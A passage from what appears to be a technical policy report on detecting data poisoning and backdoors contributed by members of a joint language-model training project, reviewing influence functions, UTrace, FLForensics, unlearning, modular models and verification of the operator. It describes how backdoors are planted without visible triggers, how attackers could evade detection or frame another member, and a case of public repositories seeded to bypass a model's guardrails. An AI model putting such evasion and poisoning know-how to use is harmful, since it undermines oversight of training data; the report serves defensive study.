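Suppose institute 4 supplies 40,000 court judgments that all open with the same formula and close with the same paragraph of law. Every model trained on them learns to continue the opening in the same way, while a model trained without them does not. In the table of effects, the judgments could form a stronger group than institute 7's poison. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for collections of captioned images, also looks for examples that reinforce one another, and acknowledges that natural repetition can produce similar values.

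The project should therefore have someone read the documents in a strong group before deciding whether to delete them. A lawyer can recognise a standard court formula in a minute. Automatic deletion would also damage a project with no attacker, because a rule that removes the top 10% does so even when all the data is clean. Pichler and colleagues note that researchers almost always test defences only on poisoned models and don't report the rate of false alarms on clean ones.

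### When the trigger is not in the text

Some attacks plant a backdoor without showing the trigger during training. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) was the first to do this reliably with image classifiers trained from scratch. The researchers slightly changed a few training images, and the classifiers later responded to a visible patch that appeared in none of those images.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) did something similar with language models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models learned to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training text. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens and did not lower benchmark scores. The researchers wanted to help publishers prove that someone had trained a model on their data, but they warn that attackers could use the same approach.

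Contributed documents make poor test inputs for such an attack, because none of them sets off the backdoor. The poisoned documents might still form a group, but nobody appears to have checked. Leaving out the contributor still removes the backdoor, though the testers would need another way to find the trigger. Ordinary filters offer some protection for now. Bouaziz and colleagues found that the poisoned text in their experiments was visibly garbled and that a standard quality classifier marked all of it as low quality, but they expect that further work could make it harder to spot.

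The effect of poisoned data can also depend on the clean data around it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found poisoned examples that taught a model almost nothing by themselves but planted a backdoor when combined with similar clean examples. In one trial with a harmless habit, answering in German, adding the clean examples raised the rate of German answers to prompts with the trigger from 0% to 72%. The poisoned examples contained the trigger, so they could still serve as test inputs, but only for models that had also trained on the clean examples.

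This is a problem for Design C, which adds one contribution at a time to trusted data. If the trusted data contain nothing similar to the poisoned documents, institute 7's contribution may look harmless. Leaving out one contributor at a time is safer because the other members' data stay in. But if institute 3 supplied most of the similar clean data, leaving it out might also weaken the backdoor and bring suspicion on an honest member.

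### Applying the method to language models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have used the search for strong groups on a language model trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues considered datamodels computationally infeasible for language models even at the modest scale of their experiments. In the joint project, training 100,000 models of 600 million parameters, each on half the text, would take about 2,300 times as much compute as the joint run. The table of effects for institute 7's documents alone would have about 240 trillion entries.

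In the closest experiment, Meeus and colleagues did compute a full table for a language model, but it covered only 1,500 records in a short final stage of training. Their near-duplicates were also almost identical, whereas poisoned documents may share only a short trigger and what follows it.

Poison would also be much rarer than in the image experiments, making up only 0.0016% of institute 7's documents, about 1/900 of the lowest share that Khaddaj and colleagues tried. Suppose the method still matched its best detection score of 95.5, and the scores of clean and poisoned documents followed bell curves of equal width. The top 0.1% of institute 7's documents, roughly 15,500, would then include about 60 of the 250 poisoned ones. A reviewer who read 1,000 of these 15,500 would see about four poisoned documents, whereas 1,000 random documents from institute 7 would have less than a 2% chance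 of including any.

Most recent work on language models searches for the data behind a known bad behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) almost perfectly identified the backdoor examples that made up 5% of a 5,000-example fine-tuning set, but it needed a prompt that already set off the backdoor. *f-INE* (2025) looked for instructions that had turned a model against Joe Biden. It ranked more than 60% of them in the most influential fifth of the data, compared with 44% for an earlier method, but the researchers had to know that Biden was the target. These methods would help a project after the ablation models have revealed a slant.

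*SCOUT* (2025), which protects language models that sort texts into classes, comes closer to finding an unknown trigger. It trains a temporary classifier on part of the data, then searches the training texts for words that consistently push the classifier towards one class. A model that writes text has no fixed classes, but a joint project could use the documents' gains instead. The testers would look for strings that keep appearing just before the gain jumps, then try them on all eleven models, as they would a scanner's suggestions. They could tell a trigger from a court formula because the trigger would produce the attacker's behaviour rather than more legal prose.

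This would take little compute beyond the 3% for scoring the documents, but nobody appears to have tried it. It should work best for a backdoor that changes the text abruptly, such as by switching it to gibberish or another language. If the trigger only makes the next paragraph slightly more favorable to one government, the gain after the trigger may be no larger than in millions of untampered documents.

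Keenan and colleagues' detector might help with such cases, because it is based on how a model produces an answer rather than how surprising the answer is. They ran it on inputs to a finished model, but the testers could run it on passages from the contributions instead. The detector might also flag honest passages that the model has memorised, so the project would first have to measure its false-alarm rate on trusted documents from the training data.

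## Estimating a contributor's effect without full retraining

In Design B, training a reference model and ten ablation models takes nearly half as much compute as the joint run, even with one seed each. Several shortcuts take less compute, but each has a drawback. Testers can estimate from a finished model how removing a document would have changed it, but these estimates are often wrong. They can partly retrain the model, but this may leave traces of the contribution in it. The project can also build the joint model from parts that it can switch off, but the parts then learn less from one another.

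### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates how a model's answer would change if one document had been missing from training. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, give the standard formula, which Koh and Liang introduced to deep learning in 2017:

influence of document *z* on an answer ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*(answer) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

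Here *n* is the number of training documents. The gradient *g* lists, for each parameter, how the model's error on a text would change if that parameter rose slightly. The Hessian *H* is a table of how the gradient changes as the parameters move. A positive result means the model would be worse at producing the answer without the document. To estimate the effect of a whole contribution, the testers add up the results for its documents.

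The formula assumes that the training error has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neural networks meet neither condition. *H* is also far too large to calculate, with 3.6 × 10¹⁷ entries for a 600-million-parameter model. EK-FAC approximates *H*, while TRAK shrinks every gradient to a short list of numbers by random projection and combines the results from several trained models. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that TRAK's simplification of the model adds substantial error but still separates highly influential documents from the rest. TRAK may miss influential documents if the lists are too short.

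Calculating a gradient for every document takes about as much compute as training on all of them once. For one 600-million-parameter model in Design B, that is about 5% of the joint run's compute. The testers can reuse the gradients for other questions.

### How well the estimates predict retraining

Researchers usually check such estimates by removing random sets of training examples, retraining, and correlating the predicted changes with the real ones. A correlation of 1 means the method ranks the changes perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

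Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) tested their method, *MAGIC*, by removing 1% of the data at a time. MAGIC reached a correlation of 0.96 on small photographs, compared with 0.25 for the best older method. On a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing.

MAGIC calculates the influence function exactly for one training run. It works backwards from the last training step to the first, tracking how a slightly different weight on each document would have changed the final answer. Each question takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a 600-million-parameter model in Design B, that would be 14–23% of the joint run's compute, so beyond two or three questions, training the eleven models would take less compute. However, one backward pass can cover a weighted sum of many questions,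 such as the average probability of a flattering answer over 1,000 prompts. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) uses this to estimate the effects on many separate questions from fewer passes, and tests the method on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

MAGIC's predictions were nearly perfect when 1% of the training data was removed but worse at 20%, because the method extrapolates linearly from the full training set. Removing one of ten equal contributions takes out 10% of the data, which falls between those two cases.

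Long training runs are a more serious obstacle. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to language models with 86 and 152 million parameters that learned arithmetic from scratch. In the smaller model, the numbers that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, this compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 45% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Capping the numbers fixed the overflow, but the predictions correlated with the results of retraining at only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, no better than chance.

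MAGIC worked well over short stretches, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.99 in four 100-step windows of the larger model's training. But 100 steps cover only a small part of a contribution. Scores for individual blocks of text also did not carry over to runs with other seeds (correlations of at most 0.09), though patterns for whole families of text, such as worked examples, did. This favours judging contributors rather than documents. Even so, worked examples were heavily overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so their scores would partly cancel when added up, hiding much of their importance.

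Other recent tests on language models point to further errors:

- A document can score high because it shares some incidental feature with the question, as *Under the Influence* (2026) warns. Institute 5's articles on Paraguay could seem responsible for a biased answer about Paraguay that came from someone else's text.
- Duplicated documents make the scores less accurate, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). Averaging over a whole document also drowns out the few words that matter, which in a poisoned document may be the trigger and what follows it.
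- The choice of measurement can decide the result. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), a gradient method searched for the examples behind a conditional backdoor in a model with roughly 8 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.79 when it used the model's error on the whole response, but 0.52 when it used only the explanation.

Even checking the estimates takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes 2,550 runs to measure the true effects of 50 training examples on a small language model. The runs covered 50 seeds, each with one model trained on all the data and 50 models that each left out one example.

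### Why influence scores miss poisoned data

Hammoudeh and Lowd identified a reason why these methods overlook poison in particular. Once a model predicts a training example confidently, its error on that example is close to zero, and so is the gradient. The formula multiplies by this gradient, so it gives low scores to the examples the model has learned best, including those that make up a successful backdoor.

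They demonstrated this by adding 150 handwritten zeros, labelled as aeroplanes, to 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes. The classifier could only have learned about zeros from those 150 images, but the standard methods did not rank them as influential when it classified another zero. Dividing each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts, improved one measure of accuracy by up to 25 times.

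Influence functions, like leaving out one contributor at a time, fail to detect poison in a saturated model. They estimate what would change if a document counted slightly less, and in a saturated model almost nothing would.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, measured how much poison the scores miss in image classifiers. In most cases 0.25% or 1% of the training images were poisoned, and the researchers started from one picture that the finished model misclassified. Their own method builds on EK-FAC by blurring or rotating that picture and giving it a random label. The influence of poisoned images then drops sharply, while that of clean images shows no clear trend. The method flags a training image if its influence drops under nearly all the alterations.

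In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of poisoned images that the method found, and the second is the percentage of flagged images that were poisoned.

| Attack | TRAK | EK-FAC | Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, faint pattern | 70.6 / 1.4 | 100 / 2.9 | 100 / 13.3 |
| 10 classes, true labels kept | 49.8 / 1.0 | 17.4 / 0.8 | 19.4 / 3.3 |
| 10 classes, visible patch | 93.6 / 1.9 | 67.1 / 2.8 | 99.1 / 17.6 |
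| 100 classes, faint pattern | 96.8 / 0.5 | 96.8 / 0.9 | 100 / 2.9 |
| 100 classes, true labels kept | 48.0 / 0.2 | 47.2 / 0.4 | 62.4 / 2.1 |
| 100 classes, visible patch | 100 / 1.4 | 70.0 / 3.2 | 96.9 / 37.3 |

In the second row, 1% of all images were poisoned, so TRAK did no better than picking images at random. Retraining without the images that Δ-Influence flagged ended all six attacks, while the next best methods ended three. Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the poisoned images in the second row, but removing them was enough to end the attack. Removing the other 80.6% instead left the attack fully effective, so it depended on a minority of the poisoned images.

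Even in the best case, most of the flagged images were clean. This matters less for identifying a contributor than for identifying single poisoned images. Suppose ten contributors had each supplied 5,000 of the images in the first row, and one of them had supplied all 500 poisoned ones. That contributor would have about 800 flagged images, and the others about 330 each. Counting flags by contributor would not help if poison were as rare as institute 7's. If a method flagged 1% of clean documents, each institute would have about 155,000 flagged, and that number would vary by about 400 by chance, so institute 7's 250 extra documents would not stand out.

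Li and colleagues also tried starting from a known poisoned training image instead of a misclassified picture. When they repeated the trial in the second row this way, the attack survived completely. On larger photographs with a visible patch, using ten misclassified pictures instead of one raised the share of flagged images that were really poisoned from 49% to 67%.

### Tracing a bad output to its source

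When a bad output is found in use, the testers don't have to guess the trigger. They can run the input that produced the output on the ablation models they already have. This reduces the number of comparisons from 10,000 to ten, which lowers the cut-off from 4.6 to about 2.8 standard errors. With three runs of each model and a known σ, the testers can detect effects of 3σ instead of 4.4σ.

A project with no ablation models can therefore gain much more by training them after an incident than before it. But the small models may not learn the backdoor, and two guilty members can still shield each other. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) prove that this shielding is complete in an idealised case. If a single model can fit both the clean and the poisoned data as well as possible, then training on any mixture of the two produces the same set of best models. Removing one of two identical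 poisoned datasets only changes the proportions of the mixture, so the backdoor stays.

Their own method does not remove anything. It asks which owner's data pushed the model towards the bad output:

score of example *z* = sum over saved versions of the model of [learning rate × similarity of direction between *g*(*z*) and *g*(bad output)]

score of an owner = average of its *k* highest-scoring examples

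An example's score does not depend on how many copies other contributors hold, so contributors with poisoned data cannot mask each other's effect. Averaging only the top-scoring examples in a dataset, 32 in the photograph trials, prevents a small amount of poison from being diluted by mostly honest data.

The researchers divided 50,000 small photographs among ten owners and spread the poison over one to four of them. They compared UTrace with Camel, an earlier method that uses approximate *unlearning*. Camel briefly trains the finished model to forget each owner's data in turn and checks whether the misclassification goes away. The researchers set both methods' thresholds to give 0.1% false alarms on clean models. The table gives the percentage of guilty owners that each method flagged.

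| Attack | UTrace, one guilty owner | UTrace, four | Unlearning, one | Unlearning, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 99.8 | 95.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Similar images mislabelled | 72.2 | 24.0 | 92.1 | 1.6 |
| True labels kept, one target image | 50.0 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| True labels kept, trigger never shown | 35.3 | 0.2 | 79.4 | 9.4 |
| Visible patch with random label noise | 99.5 | 95.3 | 22.1 | 0 |
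| Visible patch that shifts every class | 100 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 18.7 |

UTrace falsely flagged at most 0.15% of honest owners in these trials, while unlearning falsely flagged up to 2.5%. Rose and colleagues designed the last two attacks to defeat unlearning. In the last one, the backdoor works only if the model still recognises the original class, so unlearning an honest owner's pictures also weakens the backdoor and makes that owner look guilty.

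UTrace did badly at flagging guilty owners when subtle poison was spread over several of them, but it was better at ranking them. In the third row, the highest-ranked owner was always guilty, even with four guilty owners, when none of them crossed the threshold. A project could therefore use the ranking to choose which contributions to leave out together in a retraining run. On film reviews poisoned with a distinctive writing style, UTrace flagged 81% of guilty owners in one comparison, while unlearning flagged 5%.

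UTrace can store shortened gradients during training, so an owner that later withdraws its data cannot block the investigation. At the settings for photographs, which keep 64 numbers per example from each of 50 saved versions of the model, the ten institutes' 155 million documents would need about 2 terabytes. Computing the gradients is harder than storing them. Even with UTrace's shortcut of using only the last layer's gradients, each saved version has to process all the text again, which takes about a third of the compute of training on it. For a 600-million-parameter model in Design B, 50 versions would take about 77% as much compute as the joint run. Five versions would take about 8%, but the scores may be poor if none of the five was saved while the model was learning the backdoor.

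### Using the updates from federated learning

Under federated learning, the project already has a separate record of each member's effect. Each centre, or *client*, sends the server an update that shows how its data would change the model. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, present a method called FLForensics that saves these updates every ten rounds. When somebody reports a misclassified input, the method calculates for each client:

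score = −(sum over saved rounds of [learning rate × *g*(bad output) · client's update])

This estimates how far the client's updates, taken together, made the bad output more likely.

An honest client can also score high. If an attacker makes a model classify marked pictures as birds, a client with many real bird pictures also pushes the model towards "bird". FLForensics therefore calculates a second score for the same label on a neutral input, which can be random noise. Honest clients with many bird pictures score high on both, whereas attackers score high only on the first. The method groups clients with similar pairs of scores and flags the groups that fit the attackers' pattern.

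Jia and colleagues tested the method on five datasets and three attacks, usually with 100 clients, 20% of them malicious. It wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of honest clients. It missed malicious clients in only two of the 15 cases, 10% of them in one and 12.5% in the other. Without the neutral input, it wrongly flagged 10–16% of honest clients in 13 of the 15 cases. Spreading the attack over more clients made little difference. With 40% of clients malicious, the method missed 5% of the malicious clients and flagged no honest ones.

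Attackers could evade FLForensics mainly by weakening their attack. When each malicious client attacked in only a fifth of the rounds, chosen at random, FLForensics missed 35% of those clients, but the backdoor then worked only 20% of the time. A state that needs its backdoor to work just once might accept that success rate.

In a joint project, testers can use the neutral input to protect institute 5. If the bad output is a false statement in Guaraní, they can also score every institute on an ordinary Guaraní sentence. However, ten institutes may be too few for the grouping step. At the worst false-alarm rate in the trials, the chance of accusing at least one of nine honest institutes would also be about 29%. This method and UTrace were both tried on classifiers, not on models that write text. Both also start from a reported incident, and Rose and colleagues warn that a malicious user could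 submit a false report to incriminate a data owner.

### Restarting from a saved version

If the project saved a copy of the model before training on any of institute 7's text, the testers can continue training from that copy and leave the text out. Suppose the project trains on the ten contributions one after another and saves the model before each. Leaving out the first institute means retraining on the other nine, but leaving out the last requires no retraining. Producing all ten ablation models this way takes half as much compute as training each from the start. However, a model may partly forget what it learned early, so training in sequence can make late contributions look more important than early ones.

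Most projects mix their sources throughout training, so every saved version of the model has been trained on some of institute 7's text. Restarting from the halfway point without institute 7's data tests only the second half of its contribution. The model would already have been trained on about 125 of the institute's 250 poisoned documents, which may be enough to create the backdoor.

Lee and colleagues used restarts to measure how much whole families of text contribute. They continued training their larger model 18 times from the point where it had begun to solve a kind of arithmetic problem. Each run left out either one family or a random selection of text of the same size. The model solved an average of 148 of 200 test problems after random removal, 126 without simple arithmetic facts, and none without worked examples. Short continuations can therefore show a large effect clearly.

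Leaving out web text improved the score by 15 problems, but it also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining text from 50% to 57%. This result could easily mislead testers into concluding that the web text was harmful.

A restart can also miss how earlier text prepared the model to learn from later text. In another trial, Lee and colleagues trained one model on program code and another on web text, neither containing arithmetic, then gave both the same arithmetic lessons. The model trained on code solved 130 of 200 problems, while the one trained on web text solved 26. Restarting at the beginning of the lessons would not measure the earlier text's contribution to that difference.

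### Unlearning a contribution

Testers can also start from the finished model and try to remove the influence of institute 7's text. The simplest way is to continue training on everyone else's data so that this influence fades. Other methods raise the model's error on institute 7's text, or weaken the parameters that matter most to it.

Li and colleagues compared five approaches on the images Δ-Influence flagged. Continuing to train the model without those images removed the poison about as well as retraining from scratch, with little loss of accuracy. Raising the model's error on those images and weakening parameters each removed the poison too, but damaged the model because so many of the flagged images were clean. A fifth method failed to remove the poison. But earlier work they cite found that unlearning methods could not remove the attack that keeps true labels, even when they had all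 the poisoned images, although full retraining could.

Traces of a document remain after unlearning because a model does not store each document separately. Institute 7's text changed parameters that the model also uses for other things, and all later training built on those changes. Unlearning may stop the model from repeating the text without undoing everything the model learned from it. If the remaining data never contains a backdoor's trigger, training on that data does not penalize the backdoor.

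If the backdoor survives unlearning, institute 7 looks innocent. If unlearning damages the model in general, behaviours that the contribution never caused also disappear. Unlearning a random set of documents of the same size would show how much of the change is general damage. Unlearning also saves less compute than it seems to. In Rose and colleagues' trial, unlearning all ten owners in turn took about as much compute as a full training run.

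### Models built for removal

If a project expects to need the test, the simplest design for the joint model is to train a separate model on each contribution and let the models vote. Jia and colleagues describe a federated defence of this kind, which trains each model on a subset of the clients. With one model per institute, the project can leave out institute 7 by ignoring its model's vote, and the result is exactly what it would have been without that institute's data. Training ten models on a tenth of the text each takes no more compute than training one model of the same size on all of it.

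SISA, a 2021 scheme for deleting data on request, divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each shard and saves each model at intervals. Deleting a document then means retraining only one model, starting from the last saved version that had not been trained on that document. In a joint project, the data should be divided into shards by contributor, although SISA does not require this.

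The drawback is that each model learns from only a small part of the data. A model trained only on institute 5's text might learn Guaraní but little about law or programming. Voting also works much better for choosing a label than for writing a report.

Modular models are designed to keep more of the benefit of pooling data. FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, starts from a shared model trained on public data. Each data owner trains its own module alongside a frozen copy of the shared model, and the finished model combines the modules. Users can leave out a module without retraining.

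This would greatly reduce the computation needed for the designs that handle overlapping contributions. Ten modules have 1,024 combinations, and the testers could question all of them without training another model. They could then calculate exact Shapley values for the modular model. No module trains on text from two institutes, so two members with 125 poisoned documents each could not together reach the threshold in one module, although their modules might still interact when combined.

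If a behaviour vanishes when the testers switch off institute 7's module, it depends on that module and probably comes from institute 7's text. But the module might only have been passing on something from the shared model, such as the ability to write Guaraní. If the behaviour remains, another module may also produce it.

Switching off modules cannot test the shared model. If the shared model stayed frozen while the owners trained their modules, their private text cannot have changed it, but poison in the public data would still affect every combination of modules. If the project trained the shared parts and the modules together, institute 7's text also changed the shared parts, and switching off its module removes only some of what the model learned from that text. In either case, the result applies only to the modular model. An ordinary joint model trained on the same text may have learned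 a backdoor that no module learned.

The table compares these methods with retraining one model of the same size for each contributor. The compute figures are rough and leave out the original training run.

| Method | Compute, in training runs | Needs a known bad behaviour? | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, TRAK | one or more, reusable for many questions | yes | misses well-learned poison and flags many clean documents |
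| MAGIC | 3–5 per question | yes | fails over long runs and is less accurate for large removals |
| UTrace | about a third per saved version | yes | misses subtle poison spread over several owners |
| FLForensics | very little, but needs stored updates | yes | misses weak or occasional attacks |
| Restarting from a saved version | the part of training that remains, per contributor | no | keeps the effects of text read before the restart |
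| Unlearning | about one for ten contributors | no, but needed to check that it worked | leaves traces or damages unrelated behaviour |
| Separate model per contributor | none | no | applies only to a weaker model that votes |
| Removable modules | none | no | cannot test the shared parts |

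## What a flagged contribution proves and who should run the test

If the test flags institute 7, the chance that somebody tampered with its data depends on how common tampering is, how often the test catches it, and how often the test flags honest data. Nobody has measured these rates for a joint language model, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 20 of 1,000 contributions contain tampering, and the test catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

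| | Contributions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered with | 20 | 12 |
| Honest | 980 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 61 |

Only 12 of the 61 flagged contributions contain tampering, so a flag means about a 20% chance of it. The general rule is:

odds of tampering after a flag = odds before × (catch rate / false-alarm rate)

Here the odds rise from 2:98 to about 1:4.

The same arithmetic counts against using lie detectors to screen government staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a polygraph more accurate than any in real use. Between 95% and 99.5% of those who failed would be innocent. If the same polygraph were used on 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty.

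A joint project moves from the first situation towards the second once it has found a backdoor in the joint model and ruled out the shared base as the source. If exactly one of ten members planted the backdoor, each member has a 10% chance of being responsible before the test, and a flag raises the flagged member's chance to about 57%.

A stricter threshold also helps if it works as intended. If the test flagged only 0.1% of honest contributions and still caught 60% of the tampering, a flag would mean a 92% chance of tampering. But in the trials by Rose and colleagues, unlearning wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of honest owners, even though the threshold was meant to flag only 0.1%. At 2.5%, a flag would mean only a 33% chance of tampering.

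### Why a second test must be independent

If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would flag about 7 of the 12 contributions with tampering and 2 or 3 of the 49 honest ones. A contribution flagged by both tests would have about a 75% chance of containing tampering. However, a project that acted only on two flags would miss 64% of the tampering, compared with 40% using one test.

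Rerunning the same test with new seeds helps much less. Suppose 40 of the 49 false alarms arose because the text was unusual and nine arose by chance. New seeds would clear nearly all of the nine but none of the 40, so the chance of tampering would rise only from 20% to about 23%. The National Research Council describes a similar problem in polygraph testing, where examiners who all follow the same precise but mistaken scoring rules agree more often but are less accurate.

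Better second tests use a different kind of evidence. If testers find a string in institute 7's documents that sets off bad behaviour in the joint model, unusual language doesn't explain that behaviour. Records of where each document came from are also independent of the ablation models. Design C, which adds a contribution to trusted data, is only partly independent because unusual text will stand out there too.

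### Innocent explanations

Even a real effect, one that persists across seeds, can have an innocent cause:

- **Distinctive content.** Institute 5 supplies nearly all the Guaraní, so many behaviours change without its text.
- **Poor quality.** Institute 7 may have scanned programming manuals from the 1990s, which teach unsafe ways to build a login page.
- **A poisoned public source.** In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on them, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. An institute that collected the same repositories in good faith would have supplied the same poison.
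- **A compromised AI model.** If an institute used a tampered model to translate or write some of its text, the text may carry the tampering along.
- **An intruder or a disloyal employee.** A foreign intelligence service may have altered the files or recruited someone on the staff, without the institute or its government knowing.

The test can therefore identify which contribution caused a problem, but not who was responsible or whether they intended it. Good records narrow the possibilities. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the source address and collection date of each document and, for synthetic text, the name of the model that generated it. They also recommend that several parties approve any change to a dataset. If each institute signs a fingerprint of its files on delivery, the project can at least tell whether someone altered them afterwards.

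### Casting suspicion on another member

A member might imitate another's data to frame it, but simple imitation should fail because the testers use delivery records to decide whose data to remove. If institute 3 writes poisoned pages in the style of institute 7 and delivers them as its own, the backdoor disappears when the testers leave out institute 3's data. Imitation could still mislead people who read the documents, or software that traces behaviour to similar text.

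A cleverer attacker would get the poison into institute 7's real contribution, for example by planting it on a website that institute 7 is known to copy. The poisoned data would then be correctly labeled as institute 7's, but it would be wrong to conclude that institute 7 was the attacker.

Two colluding members might be able to make institute 7 look guilty without touching its data. As an earlier section described, some poisoned examples work only when the training set also contains similar clean ones. Suppose institute 7 supplies those clean examples, while institutes 3 and 4 each supply enough poison for the backdoor to work with them. The backdoor would survive leaving out institute 3 or 4, because the other still supplies the poison, but it would disappear without institute 7, the only innocent member of the three. Nobody appears to have tried this, but it follows from two effects that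 researchers have measured separately. Adding institute 7's text to trusted data would not produce the backdoor, so that check is worth running before accusing anyone.

### What to do after a flag

The National Research Council advises agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate further. For a joint project, the following order puts the most expensive and damaging steps last.

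1. **Repeat the comparison with new seeds.** This removes most false alarms due to chance.
2. **Halve the contribution repeatedly.** Divide institute 7's 15.5 million documents into 1,000 batches and train a model without 500 of them. If the behaviour vanishes, the cause is among those 500, and otherwise it is among the rest. Divide that group again. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, about ten rounds lead to a single batch if one batch is responsible.
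3. **Have people read what remains.** If all 250 poisoned documents are in one batch of 15,500, a reviewer who reads 200 at random has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one. Reviewers should come from several members and judge separately. They should also read batches from other institutes without knowing which one is under suspicion.
4. **Hear the contributor.** By now there are particular documents to ask about. The institute can show where it got them, who had access and whether a model wrote them.
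5. **Retrain without the responsible data.** The joint model itself still has the backdoor, and removing it reliably may take another full training run. The testers should then try the trigger on the new model, in case another member or the shared base supplied the same poison.

The project should also set a deadline for reaching a verdict. The National Research Council recounts that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in effect suspended, some for years, which devastated morale. A state under indefinite suspicion might leave the project and withdraw its data.

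Halving takes about 46% of the joint run's compute in Design B, because each of the ten models is trained on nearly all the text. With trusted data, the ten rounds together take less than 0.5%, because the testers continue from a model already trained on those data and add only half of the contribution, then a quarter, and so on. But the rounds must happen one after another, and mistakes accumulate. If the testers have a 5% chance of choosing the wrong half in each round, they get all ten right only 60% of the time. They should therefore finish by training one model that leaves out only the final batch.

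### Where halving fails

Halving assumes that the cause is in one half or the other. Testers can check this by training two models in each round, one without each half. Suppose that about 200 poisoned documents are enough to plant the backdoor:

| Without the first half | Without the second half | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour vanishes | Behaviour remains | The cause is in the first half |
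| Behaviour remains | Behaviour vanishes | The cause is in the second half |
| Behaviour remains | Behaviour remains | Each half has enough poison, such as 250 documents |
| Behaviour vanishes | Behaviour vanishes | Both halves are needed, such as 125 documents in each |

In the third row, testers who train only one model per round would wrongly conclude that the cause is in the half they kept. Rose and colleagues proved shielding for different owners' datasets, and it should also apply to two halves of one contribution. If the testers added each half separately to trusted data, the backdoor would appear both times, and they could then pursue either half.

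The case in the fourth row is harder. If institute 7 spread 250 poisoned documents evenly over all its batches, no single batch is responsible. The testers would have to look for the documents another way, such as by their gains in probability.

A slant in a newspaper archive also has no single source. An effect of 20 percentage points might fall to about 10 in the first round and 5 in the second, and keep shrinking until the testers can't distinguish it from chance differences. In this case they can stop early, because a sample of the articles will probably show the slant.

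### Checking the operator

Whoever runs the test needs the training recipe and, to halve or read a flagged contribution, everyone's data. Under the federated arrangement that Abecassis and colleagues mention, only institute 7 could halve its own contribution, so the suspected institute would be investigating itself.

An operator with full access can also cheat. When it retrains without institute 7's text, it could add clean code to the training data, so that a security hole disappears and seems to have come from institute 7. Or it could leave out the test questions that would expose its own government's poison. Members therefore need evidence that each ablation model was trained on exactly the text the operator declared.

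The simplest way to get evidence is to repeat the whole run, which *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) calls the brute-force solution. That is unrealistic for a joint model, but a suspicious member could repeat one 600-million-parameter ablation run in Design B using about 4% of the joint run's compute.

Spot checks take less computation than full retraining. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer first commits to saved versions of the model by publishing a fingerprint of them. A verifier then repeats short stretches of training, which are drawn at random only after the trainer has committed. If the trainer used other data in one of those stretches, repeating it produces a model that doesn't match the saved one.

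The system in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records every update during training and replays about 1% of them. It can show that a run did not use a particular text, but only if the verifier has access to the training data. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the system lengthened training by at most 19%.

In their trials, Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly over the run and detected harmful amounts almost every time. An operator could concentrate the poison in a few updates. If the system replays each update with a probability of 1%, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one of 250 altered updates, but only a 10% chance if ten are altered. Replaying 30% would raise the chance with ten to 97%. The practical version also assumes that the trainer cannot forge the output of a disguised program that signs the records, though a state with a strong intelligence service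 might be able to.

Contributors should not see the test questions beforehand, because Forethought suggests that attackers may gain a strong advantage if they can practise against an audit. But a member cannot answer an accusation based on questions it never sees. The operator can solve much of this problem by giving members a fingerprint of every question and of the scoring rules before training. If the operator flags institute 7, it reveals the relevant questions, and the members check them against the fingerprints. The operator then has to write new questions for the next test.

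In their discussion of data filters, Banerjee and Aarne warn that such secrecy concentrates power among the few people who know the whole system. Members could check on those people by occasionally planting a harmless backdoor in their own data, leaving a sealed description with a third party, and seeing whether the operator reports it.

### A joint team, an outside body or rival members

Published proposals describe three kinds of operator that might run this test. This is an inference, because none of the proposals covers leaving out contributors one at a time.

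A joint team is the easiest tester to set up. Abecassis and colleagues propose a few core facilities run by appointed leaders and overseen by member states. A team at these facilities would already have the training recipe and the computers. But its staff would come from the members being tested, and one of them could leak the test questions to their own country. The proposal includes no check for tampering by members.

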